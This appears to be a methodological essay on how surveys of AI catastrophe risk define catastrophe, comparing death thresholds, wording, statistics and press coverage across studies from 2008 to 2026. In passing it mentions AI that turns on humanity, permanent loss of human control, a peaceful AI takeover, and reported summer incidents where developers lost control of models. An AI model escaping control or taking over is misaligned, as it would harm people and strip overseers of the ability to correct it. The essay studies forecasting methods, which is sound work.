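| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
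| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |

The last column is roughly the chance that a disaster that kills a million people goes on to kill everyone. It is about one in thirty for nuclear war and one in two for AI. The median for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction.

The participants presumably knew that a nuclear war could stop short of extinction in many ways, since the attackers may hit only a few cities and people on other continents may survive. They seem to have thought that a superintelligent AI would kill hardly anyone if people kept it under control, but would be unlikely to stop at a billion deaths if it turned on humanity. The label "superintelligent AI" also contributes to the pattern because it excludes accidents such as a faulty program in a power grid, which seem to be the most likely way for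 AI to kill a limited number of people.

The ranking of the dangers depended on the death threshold. At a million deaths, AI came seventh of eight, far behind natural pandemics. At extinction, AI tied for first with nanotechnology weapons, and natural pandemics dropped to seventh. If the same respondents had been asked which danger was most likely to cause "a catastrophe", the ranking could have varied widely with the number of deaths they had in mind.

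Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zero. If that happened mostly in the extinction column, the true medians there would be lower and the curves steeper than they look. The questions also counted deaths differently. The nuclear question covered all wars together, so three wars with 400,000 deaths each would pass the million mark. Three such pandemics would not, because only the single biggest counted.

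### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used numbers to define both catastrophe and extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

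It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet this standard. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades, so the time limit excludes them even though nearly everyone would call them catastrophes.

For AI, the tournament's medians by 2100 were:

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
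| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% |

The stricter outcome reduced the experts' median by three quarters and the superforecasters' by more than four fifths. The gap between the groups was about as large as the effect of the threshold, so both the definition and the choice of respondents matter. For risks from all causes, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives experts' medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and superforecasters' medians of 9% and 1%.

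The ranking of dangers reversed here too. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI roughly ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The forecasters had probably seen the 2008 numbers, which makes this weaker confirmation of the 2008 pattern. The organisers' notes for the nuclear weapons question listed earlier estimates, including the 30%, 10% and 1% from Oxford.

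### Fifty deaths and a tenth of humanity

The best evidence on how much the death toll matters in questions about AI comes from a panel that the institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public. The 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology, and superforecasters answer the same questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about two AI disasters of very different sizes.

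In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2% by 2050 for a larger event, an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' figure is in insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

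| AI disaster by 2050 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2% | 0.88% |
| Ratio | 31 | 80 |

Most of the 31-fold difference between the respondents' two sets of answers must come from the events they were asked about. The same panel gave both sets in the same three weeks, so the difference can't be explained by a change in who took part, a year of AI progress, or an alarming news story between surveys. The respondents also gave probabilities, so they didn't have to interpret the word "plausible".

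If the institute had asked only whether AI will cause "a catastrophe" by 2050, an expert with the median views could have answered anything from 2% to 62%, depending on what they took "catastrophe" to mean.

The superforecasters thought the smaller disaster more likely than the experts did, but gave the larger one less than half the probability that the experts gave it. In the notation above, the two groups' curves cross. Which group is more worried about AI therefore depends on the size of the disaster, and a survey that left "catastrophe" undefined could have made either group look more worried. The sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration showed a similar pattern. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that they came much closer to the concerned group on a wider set of harms.

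The general public's median estimate for the smaller event was only 35%. Perhaps they trust AI more than the experts do, or perhaps many of them imagined something much worse than 50 deaths. A bus crash can kill 50 people, and most people think of an AI disaster as something bigger than that.

When asked to assume that the smaller event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The experts' median probability for the larger catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%.

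The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. For the larger catastrophe, the Bloomberg article mentions engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and an AI system that turns on humanity. Changing the death toll changes the kind of disaster people think about, as well as its size. This may be one reason the probability falls so far, since a power failure can easily kill 50 people but it's hard to see how one could kill 800 million.

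Some forecasters also reasoned that smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a smaller disaster soon would make a larger one later less likely. Others doubted this, and the institute names the 10% threshold as a point on which the forecasters disagreed.

### Slow and rapid progress

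The institute also asked for the probability of the larger catastrophe under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians, with the unconditional forecasts, which assume neither scenario, in the middle:

| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Unconditional | Rapid progress |
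|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The unconditional column is the right comparison for the 62%, because that forecast wasn't conditional on a scenario either. Comparing 62% with the 1% for slow progress would give a ratio of 62, twice the correct one.

The choice of baseline has already produced two different summaries of these numbers. The institute writes that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, and the Bloomberg article that it roughly doubles it. Both are correct, because the institute compares rapid with slow progress and Bloomberg compares it with the unconditional forecast. (By 2030 the increase over slow progress is more than twelvefold, although both probabilities are so small that rounding could account for part of it.)

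Even a fivefold increase is small compared with the effect of the threshold. The experts' median for 2050 changed more than six times as much when the threshold rose from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity as when the scenario changed from AI assisting people to AI outperforming them.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the fivefold difference doesn't measure the effect of speed alone, because forecasters who assume rapid progress may also assume other things. If AI surpasses humans by 2030, for example, governments probably did little to slow it down, and a forecaster may count that as part of the danger.

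Small probabilities are hard to express. The institute's experiment with "1 in X" answers showed how much the format alone can change the public's estimates of them, so the difference between 0.08% and 0.3% is less reliable than the difference between 2% and 62%.

### Deaths or dollars

Unlike the larger event in Wave 9, the smaller one can happen in two ways, through at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion in damage. A forecaster who gives it 62% may expect the deaths, the damage, or some mixture, and the published median doesn't separate these possibilities.

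The thresholds for deaths and financial loss are far from equal in severity. Under the Delphi study's rubric, 50 deaths would be only "substantial", while a loss of $100 billion would be "catastrophic". Other researchers who combine deaths and money have equated them at very different rates.

At Harvard's Belfer Center, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues studied how a major AI-assisted act of terrorism might happen. Casper explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some laws on advanced AI use the same figures. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a dashboard since September 2026 that collects forecasts from four AI models. One of its thresholds for harm from AI-related incidents is 100,000 deaths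 or $220 billion.

Dividing the money by the deaths shows how much damage each definition treats as equal to one death:

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| AI forecasting dashboard | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Belfer Center | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Wave 9, smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

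The highest rate of dollars per death is 20,000 times the lowest. The Belfer Center's rate is closest to the $10 million or more that American regulators typically use. When the rate is very low, as in the Delphi study, most disasters will reach the financial threshold long before the one for deaths. In Wave 9, most will reach the threshold for deaths long before the financial one, so most of the 62% probably reflects an expectation of deaths.

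Cyberattacks are the likely exception, since their harm is mostly financial. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, which would pass the Belfer Center's damage threshold but is only a tenth of Wave 9's. A forecaster who expected the smaller event to be a cyberattack must have imagined an attack that was ten times as costly or that killed people, for example by shutting down hospitals.

The requirement that the damage come from one event also matters. In the same wave, the experts' median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI was $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even with slow AI progress. Those losses will probably total more than $100 billion within about four years, though AI won't be responsible for all of them. A forecaster who added them up, as at least one expert in the Delphi study did with fraud, would have put the probability close to 100%.

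The headline of the Gazette's interview calls the Belfer Center's subject "catastrophic AI risk", while the Forecasting Research Institute uses "catastrophe" only for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. That is more than 800 million people at today's population, about 16 million times the 50 in the other definition. Both definitions are clear, but a reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" in a headline can't tell which one applies.

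### Ten million deaths

*AI and the Future of National Security*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, used a threshold between these extremes. Its survey described a catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the institute surveyed 111 national security professionals, many of them current or former officials and military officers. 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2050.

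The 40% is a share of respondents, not a probability. It resembles an agreement rate, except that the cutoff is known and is 5% for everyone. If 40% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, the median respondent's probability was below 5%.

That is compatible with the Wave 9 results. Between the two Wave 9 events, the death toll rises about 16-million-fold and the experts' median falls 31-fold. If the probability fell by the same proportion with every tenfold rise in deaths, it would fall by a little under 40% each time and reach about 5% at 10 million deaths. This calculation is rough, because the curve may not be so regular and the starting point includes disasters that reach $100 billion without killing anyone. But it suggests that the officials' and AI experts' answers may differ less than "40%" and "2%" make it seem.

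Respondents also stated the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept for the sake of continued American leadership in AI, which other surveys don't measure. This is a version of the personal cutoff *c*ᵢ in the agreement model. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above the level they would accept, while only 40% of respondents put it at 5% or more. If the two groups were similar, at least a fifth of respondents put the risk below 5% but considered it too high or only just acceptable, so a low estimate doesn't show that someone is unconcerned.

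Timing may also have affected the answers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili notes that the survey closed before that summer's incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models during cybersecurity work, and expects the incidents would have influenced the results. Wave 9 closed even earlier than that survey.

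### Harm without deaths

Defining catastrophe by a number of deaths leaves out some of the outcomes that specialists fear most. The same national security professionals answered a separate question about AI that operates beyond human control with no way to regain it, and 33% expected this within ten years. Such an AI might kill millions of people or nobody. It might be one program that copies itself around the internet and does little damage, or a system that runs every government. The question specifies that the loss of control is permanent, but not how many people it affects. Greenblatt's peaceful takeover would therefore fit this question, but not the question about deaths that produced the 40% figure.

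The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by asking separate questions about other outcomes. Its dashboard has a forecast for human disempowerment, and Wave 9 had one for the loss of democracy. The experts' median forecast was a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. That is five times the probability they gave to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 in the same scenario. Someone who considers the end of democracy in two such countries a catastrophe would find the figures for deaths alone much too reassuring.

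Asking separate questions also avoids having to decide how much loss of freedom is equivalent to a given number of deaths, which would be even harder to defend than equating deaths with an amount of money.

A fixed time limit also excludes some deaths. If AI led to a slow economic decline that killed a fifth of humanity over thirty years, the deaths in every five-year period might stay below 10%. Close to 4% of people die in any five years for ordinary reasons, and the institute doesn't explain in its summary whether those deaths count towards the 10%. If they do, a disaster would need to kill only about 500 million people to qualify, rather than more than 800 million.

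### What "caused by AI" covers

Investigators can know roughly how many people a disaster killed without knowing who or what caused it. Participants in the 2008 survey gave a 60% chance to a natural pandemic that would kill a million people. Covid-19 has since killed many more than that, but investigators still disagree about whether it spread from animals or began with a laboratory accident, and so about whether it counts as natural.

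The difficulty is likely to be greater with AI, because people will usually be involved too. One optimist in Wave 9, quoted in the Bloomberg article, thought that deaths on such a scale would most plausibly result from human decisions, and that AI would at most contribute. A forecaster who takes this view can expect a terrible war in which AI picks the targets and still give "an AI catastrophe" a very low probability. The national security professionals seem more likely to have counted such cases, since 72% of them ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats.

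The institute's summary of Wave 9 describes the larger catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. The war in which AI picks the targets seems to fit the second description but not the first. The dashboard's question for the AI models is about a catastrophe in which AI was the "proximate cause". The models' median forecast was 6% by 2050, three times the human experts' median, but the institute calls the two questions only similar.

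In the 2022 tournament, the organisers defined "proximate cause" in the question on nuclear weapons. The weapons counted as a proximate cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the year before. Deaths from both the explosions and a nuclear winter counted.

This test would settle some cases involving AI. If a program misreads a radar signal and a general launches missiles because of it, AI is a cause, even though a human gave the order. But if terrorists use an AI system to design a virus and release it two years later, the AI's involvement falls outside the one-year limit, although it was essential. And if AI is part of every army, laboratory and power grid by 2050, almost no disaster will be possible without it, so the test would count AI as a cause of almost all of them.

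Some of the Wave 9 forecasters made this last argument, writing that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others disagreed and considered the main dangers that don't involve AI substantial. The institute calculated how much of the total risk of a catastrophe this century each respondent attributed to AI. The median was about two thirds among experts if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some of the disagreement behind these medians may be about which catastrophes count as caused by AI rather than about what will happen.

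Forecasts of catastrophes from any cause avoid the problem, because forecasters don't have to decide what caused the deaths. With rapid progress, the experts' median probability that more than a tenth of humanity would die by 2100 was 15%, of which AI accounted for 10 percentage points. With slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, and AI's 30% share of the total risk implies a total of roughly 7%, though dividing medians gives only an approximate result. Rapid progress therefore adds about 8 points to both the total risk and the risk from AI. If forecasters had simply relabelled wars and pandemics as AI catastrophes, the risk from AI would have risen much more than the total.

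## Which survey results can be compared

A headline writer could attach the words "AI catastrophe" to every result in this table, and the results run from 0.08% to 77%.

| Survey | Event and threshold | Role of AI | Time horizon | Condition | Respondents | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | At least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | Its decisions "could cause" the event | This century | None | 327 NLP researchers | Agree or disagree | 36% agreed |
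| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Causes the deaths | By 2100 | None | AI experts | One percentage | Median 12% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Overall impact of high-level machine intelligence | Long run | Such machines exist | 2,704 AI researchers | 100% divided among five outcomes | Median 5%, mean 9% |
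| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Advances in AI cause it | None | None | 1,321 AI researchers | One percentage | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | Causes it | By 2100 | None | 11 concerned participants, 11 sceptics | One percentage | Medians 20% and 0.12% |
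| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025 | "Catastrophic risks", undefined | Unspecified | None | None | 111 AI experts | Five-point agreement scale | 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Any of ten harms, such as 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | Harm "occurs from" one AI risk | 2025–2030 | No new mitigations | Up to 120 people with expertise in that risk | 100 points divided among five levels | Mean 21.5% |
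| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None required | Before 2100 | None | 59 leaders | One percentage | Median 25% |
| National security survey, 2026 | At least 10 million deaths | Causes the deaths | By 2050 | None | 111 professionals | Probability | 40% gave at least 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Drives the event | By 2050 | None | Expert panel | One percentage | Median 62% |
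| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Causes the deaths | By 2030 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Expert panel | One percentage | Median 0.08% or 1% |

No two teams asked the same kind of people about the same event with the same deadline. The last column also mixes several kinds of numbers, which can differ widely even when everyone has the same event in mind.

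### Agreement rates, medians and shares

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities for one event: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Someone reporting their answers could choose any of the following:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 3% |
| Mean | 10.4% |
| Share who gave at least 5% | 40% |
| Agreement rate if "plausible" means a probability above 15% | 20% |
| Agreement rate if "plausible" means a probability above 0.3% | 90% |

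The median and the mean are probabilities, while the other three figures count people. A 36% agreement rate is therefore not a 36% probability, and it can't be converted into a median without knowing what respondents meant by "plausible". The mean depends heavily on a few people. If the most worried researcher had said 20% instead of 60%, the mean would fall to 6.4% and nothing else in the table would change.

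For "extremely bad" outcomes, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, with 58% of respondents giving at least 5% and one in ten giving at least 25%. The 58% is the figure to compare with the national security professionals' 40%, because both are shares of respondents who gave at least 5%. However, the two groups were answering about different events.

A forecast of how other people will answer a survey also differs from a forecast of the event itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute asked what percentage of panel members in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, but its report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer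 30%, even though they see no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that the error did not affect its main findings.

Ratings of concern are even harder to convert. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that a high rating could mean a scenario is especially disastrous, especially likely, or both.

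### What nested events allow

Two events are nested if the narrower one can happen only when the broader one does. A consistent respondent never gives the narrower event the higher probability. If everyone in a group is consistent, then the group's mean, its median, and the share of people who give at least any fixed probability are also no higher for the narrower event. The comparison works only if the same people answer both questions and the dates and conditions match. The events in the expert panel's two forecasts for 2050 are almost nested, because an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would almost certainly include an event that kills 50 people. The panel's medians are consistent, at 2% for the larger event and 62% for the smaller one.

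If a survey randomly splits one sample and asks each half a differently worded question, the two sets of answers can be compared almost as if the same people had answered both. Extinction from a loss of control over AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because the general question includes it. AI researchers still gave it a higher probability, and the difference was too large to be chance, which shows that the wording affected their answers.

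The rule gives no bound when the questions went to different respondents. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, and both the expert panel and the national security professionals made forecasts for 2050. The panel's median was 2% for the larger disaster, and the professionals' was below 5% for the smaller one. Even a median of 1% from the professionals would not have been a contradiction, because they could have been less worried than the panel.

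Forecasts for specific scenarios put a weaker kind of bound on a forecast that assumes no scenario. The latter is an average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The panel's median of 0.3% by 2030 with no scenario assumed lies between the 0.08% for slow progress and the 1% for rapid progress.

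The rule also helps with a press release about the Delphi study. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that experts see at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. The researchers asked for a probability for each risk but not for an overall one. Because a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is also a catastrophe from AI, the experts' average overall estimate would have to be at least the 21.5% they gave on average for dangerous capabilities. "At least 10%" is therefore correct, but the release could have said "at least 21.5%". A reader who takes 10% as the experts' overall estimate will think them less worried than they are.

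### The Delphi study and the expert panel

The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the panel's 0.08% to 1% for an AI catastrophe are both expert estimates for roughly the same five years, and they appear to disagree sharply. The last column of this table shows whether each difference between the studies should raise or lower the Delphi figure relative to the panel's.

| Difference | Delphi study | Expert panel | Push on the Delphi figure |
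|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million | Up |
| Other harms | Financial loss, blackouts and authoritarian lock-in also count | Only deaths count | Up |
| AI's role | Harm "occurs from" the risk | AI directly causes the deaths | Up |
| Coverage | One of 24 risks | Every kind of AI catastrophe | Down |
| Period | Five years from September 2025 | Roughly four and a half years from mid-2026 | Slightly up |
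| Policy | No new mitigations | No assumption | Up |
| AI progress | No assumption | Slow or rapid | Up against 0.08%, down against 1% |
| Respondents | People who claimed expertise in this risk | A broad panel that includes economists | Probably up |
| Answer format | Points divided among five levels | One percentage | Up for people with low estimates |
| Statistic | Mean | Median | Probably up |
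| Survey date | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 | Unclear |

Eight of the eleven differences raise the Delphi figure. Only coverage clearly lowers it, and this effect may be small because "dangerous capabilities" is already a very broad category.

Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters'. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and may worry most about risks in their own specialty.

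The answer format alone could also change answers substantially. In the rough model of equal shares, answers move a quarter of the way towards 20%, so an expert who would otherwise say 0.3% reports about 5%. That shift is probably an overestimate, but even a fifth of it would raise the answer above 1%.

In a footnote on a similar comparison, Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's estimates were lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, because their own definition of "catastrophic" was more lenient, for example 1 million deaths against the tournament's 800 million. A stricter definition should lower the estimates, but the difference in deaths is probably too small to explain the gap. The panel's answers imply that the probability falls by a little under 40% with each tenfold rise in deaths. At that rate, going from 1 million to 800 million deaths would cut the probability to about a quarter,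 but the Delphi figure is at least 60 times the tournament's.

The other harms probably explain more of the gap. The panel's smaller event, like the Delphi study's top level, counts $100 billion in damage. The experts' forecasts for that event imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, which isn't far from 21.5%. Neither probability sets a limit on the other, because 50 deaths are far below the Delphi study's catastrophic level and the panel's event doesn't include authoritarian lock-in. Still, 16% is a much better comparison than 0.3%, and it suggests that the two groups of experts may not disagree very much.

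Saeri and colleagues also write that their results were broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". The forecast they cite is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is far fewer deaths than their definition requires but twice the financial loss. An order of magnitude either side of 21.5% covers everything from about 2% to certainty, so most forecasts would meet that standard.

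Their introduction mentions a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats the figure when reporting the Delphi results. Experts can rate a catastrophe within five years as likelier than extinction within a century without contradiction, because extinction is a far narrower event. The 3% is the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was far lower.

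### How reports lose the wording

Readers could make most of these checks themselves if reports quoted the questions. Often the original paper already shortens the wording. Michael and colleagues labelled their catastrophe statement "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which leaves out both "plausible" and "this century". Another statement, about social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, also specifies "this century", but its label replaces this with "soon".

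Bove (2023), in the Fortune article *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, relied on these labels. The article says 36% of researchers are "warning" of such a catastrophe, but they had agreed only that one was plausible. It also says almost three quarters think AI might "soon" bring revolutionary change, but the word "soon" comes from the label. Bove found the results in an annual report from Stanford University and at one point calls the respondents "Stanford researchers". The article appeared in April 2023 and discusses the alarm that followed ChatGPT, although the respondents had answered before ChatGPT existed.

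The wording of the AI Impacts results changed in a similar way. Field writes that roughly 40% of respondents saw a greater than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI, but the respondents had answered questions about "extremely bad" outcomes and about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Since Field's own statements concern "catastrophic risks", a reader could easily compare the 40% with Field's 77% and assume that both surveys asked about the same thing.

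Field's "greater than 10%" is also wrong, but it repeats a mistake made by Grace and colleagues. They write in one sentence that up to 51.4% of respondents gave more than 10%, and elsewhere that this share gave 10% or more. Only the second version can be right, because the median for that question was exactly 10%, so no more than half of the respondents can have answered above it. Because so many people answered in round numbers, the difference between "more than 10%" and "at least 10%" could be large.

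News coverage of the Delphi study emphasized deaths, although the study's definition of catastrophe was broader. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". But an expert could have assigned the entire 21.5% probability to a wave of cyberattacks that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. The article gives the financial threshold several paragraphs later. It also wrongly reports that the chances of its five main risks all stayed above 10% with mitigations. Competition between developers fell to 7%, and false information isn't among the five risks that the researchers list as staying above 10%. The article seems to have merged two different lists of five risks.

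The researchers' own publicity was somewhat clearer about what counts as catastrophic. The University of Queensland's release lists deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also gives the full range, but only after takeaways that mention "catastrophic outcomes" without defining them. Conrad and Schober's respondents rarely looked up a definition unless warned that they needed one, and readers of a summary are unlikely to do so more often.

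Even summaries by people who know the subject well can leave out a survey's definition. The 2021 scenarios survey used a long definition of existential catastrophe that could include a nuclear war if a well-behaved AI would have prevented it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports the survey's median of 10% as the chance of an "AI-related catastrophe".

Lists of individual estimates are even less comparable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains "p(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe, and warns that some people mean extinction while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It then lists 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, without saying which outcome each meant, so readers can't apply the warning to these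 numbers.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to make results comparable is to ask every respondent about the same series of thresholds, such as 50 deaths, 1 million deaths, 10 million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction. Each threshold matches at least one existing survey, so the answers would connect results that nobody can compare now. People also tend to give consistent answers when they see events on one numerical scale. However, respondents may infer from the thresholds which answers are normal, and their first answer may influence the rest. Researchers can measure the first answer's influence by starting half of the respondents at the highest threshold and half at the lowest. Death thresholds also leave out a peaceful takeover or a dictatorship, which would need separate questions.

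A follow-up question about what respondents had in mind takes little time to ask, but sorting the answers takes much longer, and two people may sort them differently. Some respondents will also invent an event to justify an answer they gave without picturing anything specific. The follow-up should therefore come immediately after the original answer and include "nothing specific" as an option.

Of these remedies, only randomly assigning respondents to defined or undefined wordings directly measures the effect of a definition. However, it leaves fewer respondents for each wording. If Michael and colleagues had split their 327 respondents in half, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. With Field's 111 respondents, the minimum would have been about 25 points.

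Anchoring vignettes are short cases that all respondents rate, so that researchers can see how each person uses the words in a question. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues described the method in 2004, using a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address the issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents couldn't vote their government out, but they rated their own say higher than the Mexican respondents did. Everyone also rated how much say several invented people had. When King and colleagues compared respondents' self-ratings with their ratings of the invented people, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

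The calculation can be very simple. If a respondent rates two invented people at *z*₁ and *z*₂, with *z*₁ < *z*₂, the self-rating *y* gets a new score:

| Self-rating | New score |
|---|---|
| *y* < *z*₁ | 1 |
| *y* = *z*₁ | 2 |
| *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂ | 3 |
| *y* = *z*₂ | 4 |
| *y* > *z*₂ | 5 |

A respondent who rates everybody generously gets the same score as one who rates everybody harshly if both place themselves in the same position relative to the invented people they rate.

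A survey on AI could use vignettes to find out what people mean by "plausible". Respondents might read about three invented forecasters who put the probability of AI killing a million people at 0.1%, 2% and 20%, and say whether each forecaster considers the deaths plausible. Someone who says yes only for the last two has a cutoff between 0.1% and 2%. Other vignettes could test the word "catastrophe" by asking whether it applies to a ten-hour blackout across two small countries, $120 billion lost to fraud over five years, a pandemic that kills two million people, or a peaceful takeover by AI systems.

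The method assumes that respondents use a word the same way for the cases as for their own answer, and that they all understand the cases the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for a peaceful takeover, which one expert may imagine as comfortable retirement and another as captivity. The cases also take time to read, and they have to come after the main question, or they will influence what respondents picture when answering it.

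*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The options include human extinction, about a thousand people living in a space station forever, a similar number sheltering in a bunker until humans can repopulate the Earth, and an AI takeover in which perhaps 10% of people die. A single choice works only if everyone ranks the scenarios in the same order. A reader who thinks a permanent loss of control is worse than a temporary near-extinction cannot answer accurately. Asking about each scenario separately would solve this but make the poll longer.

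Researchers who improve the wording of a question can't compare its results with earlier years unless they keep the old wording for some respondents. AI Impacts did this with a question about AI safety research. Some respondents saw the old definition of such research, and others saw one with an added example about bias. Grace and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups' answers, so they combined the groups, 1,329 people in total, and continued the series. If the answers had differed, the gap would have shown how much of any change from earlier years came from the new wording.

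### A split-sample design

An experiment could combine these remedies by adding a third random group to the test that asks one group about "a catastrophe" and another about a month-long infrastructure collapse. The third group would accept or reject the statement that AI could plausibly cause the deaths of at least one million people by 2050. All three groups would describe what they pictured and give its probability. Everyone would then answer the same ladder of thresholds and a question about the month-long collapse, followed by the vignettes. Respondents could not change earlier answers, because the later questions reveal what the experiment is about.

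Random assignment should give the three groups similar beliefs, and the ladder partly checks this. If the groups give similar probabilities on the ladder but differ in how often they agreed with their first statement, the wording caused the difference. If agreement barely differs, the descriptions will show whether everyone pictured much the same event or whether changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The group that saw the statement about a million deaths also provides a second estimate of what "plausible" means, because each person in it accepts or rejects the statement and also gives a probability for the same event.

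The number of people needed per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between agreement rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 40% and 50%, this gives 384 people per group, or about 390 allowing for some unusable answers. Comparing two wordings with the undefined one creates two chances of a false alarm, and a stricter test that corrects for this needs about 465 people per group, or 1,400 across the three groups. At the 15% response rate AI Impacts had in 2023, that would mean sending about 9,300 invitations. At the 4.3% rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, it would mean sending more than 32,000.

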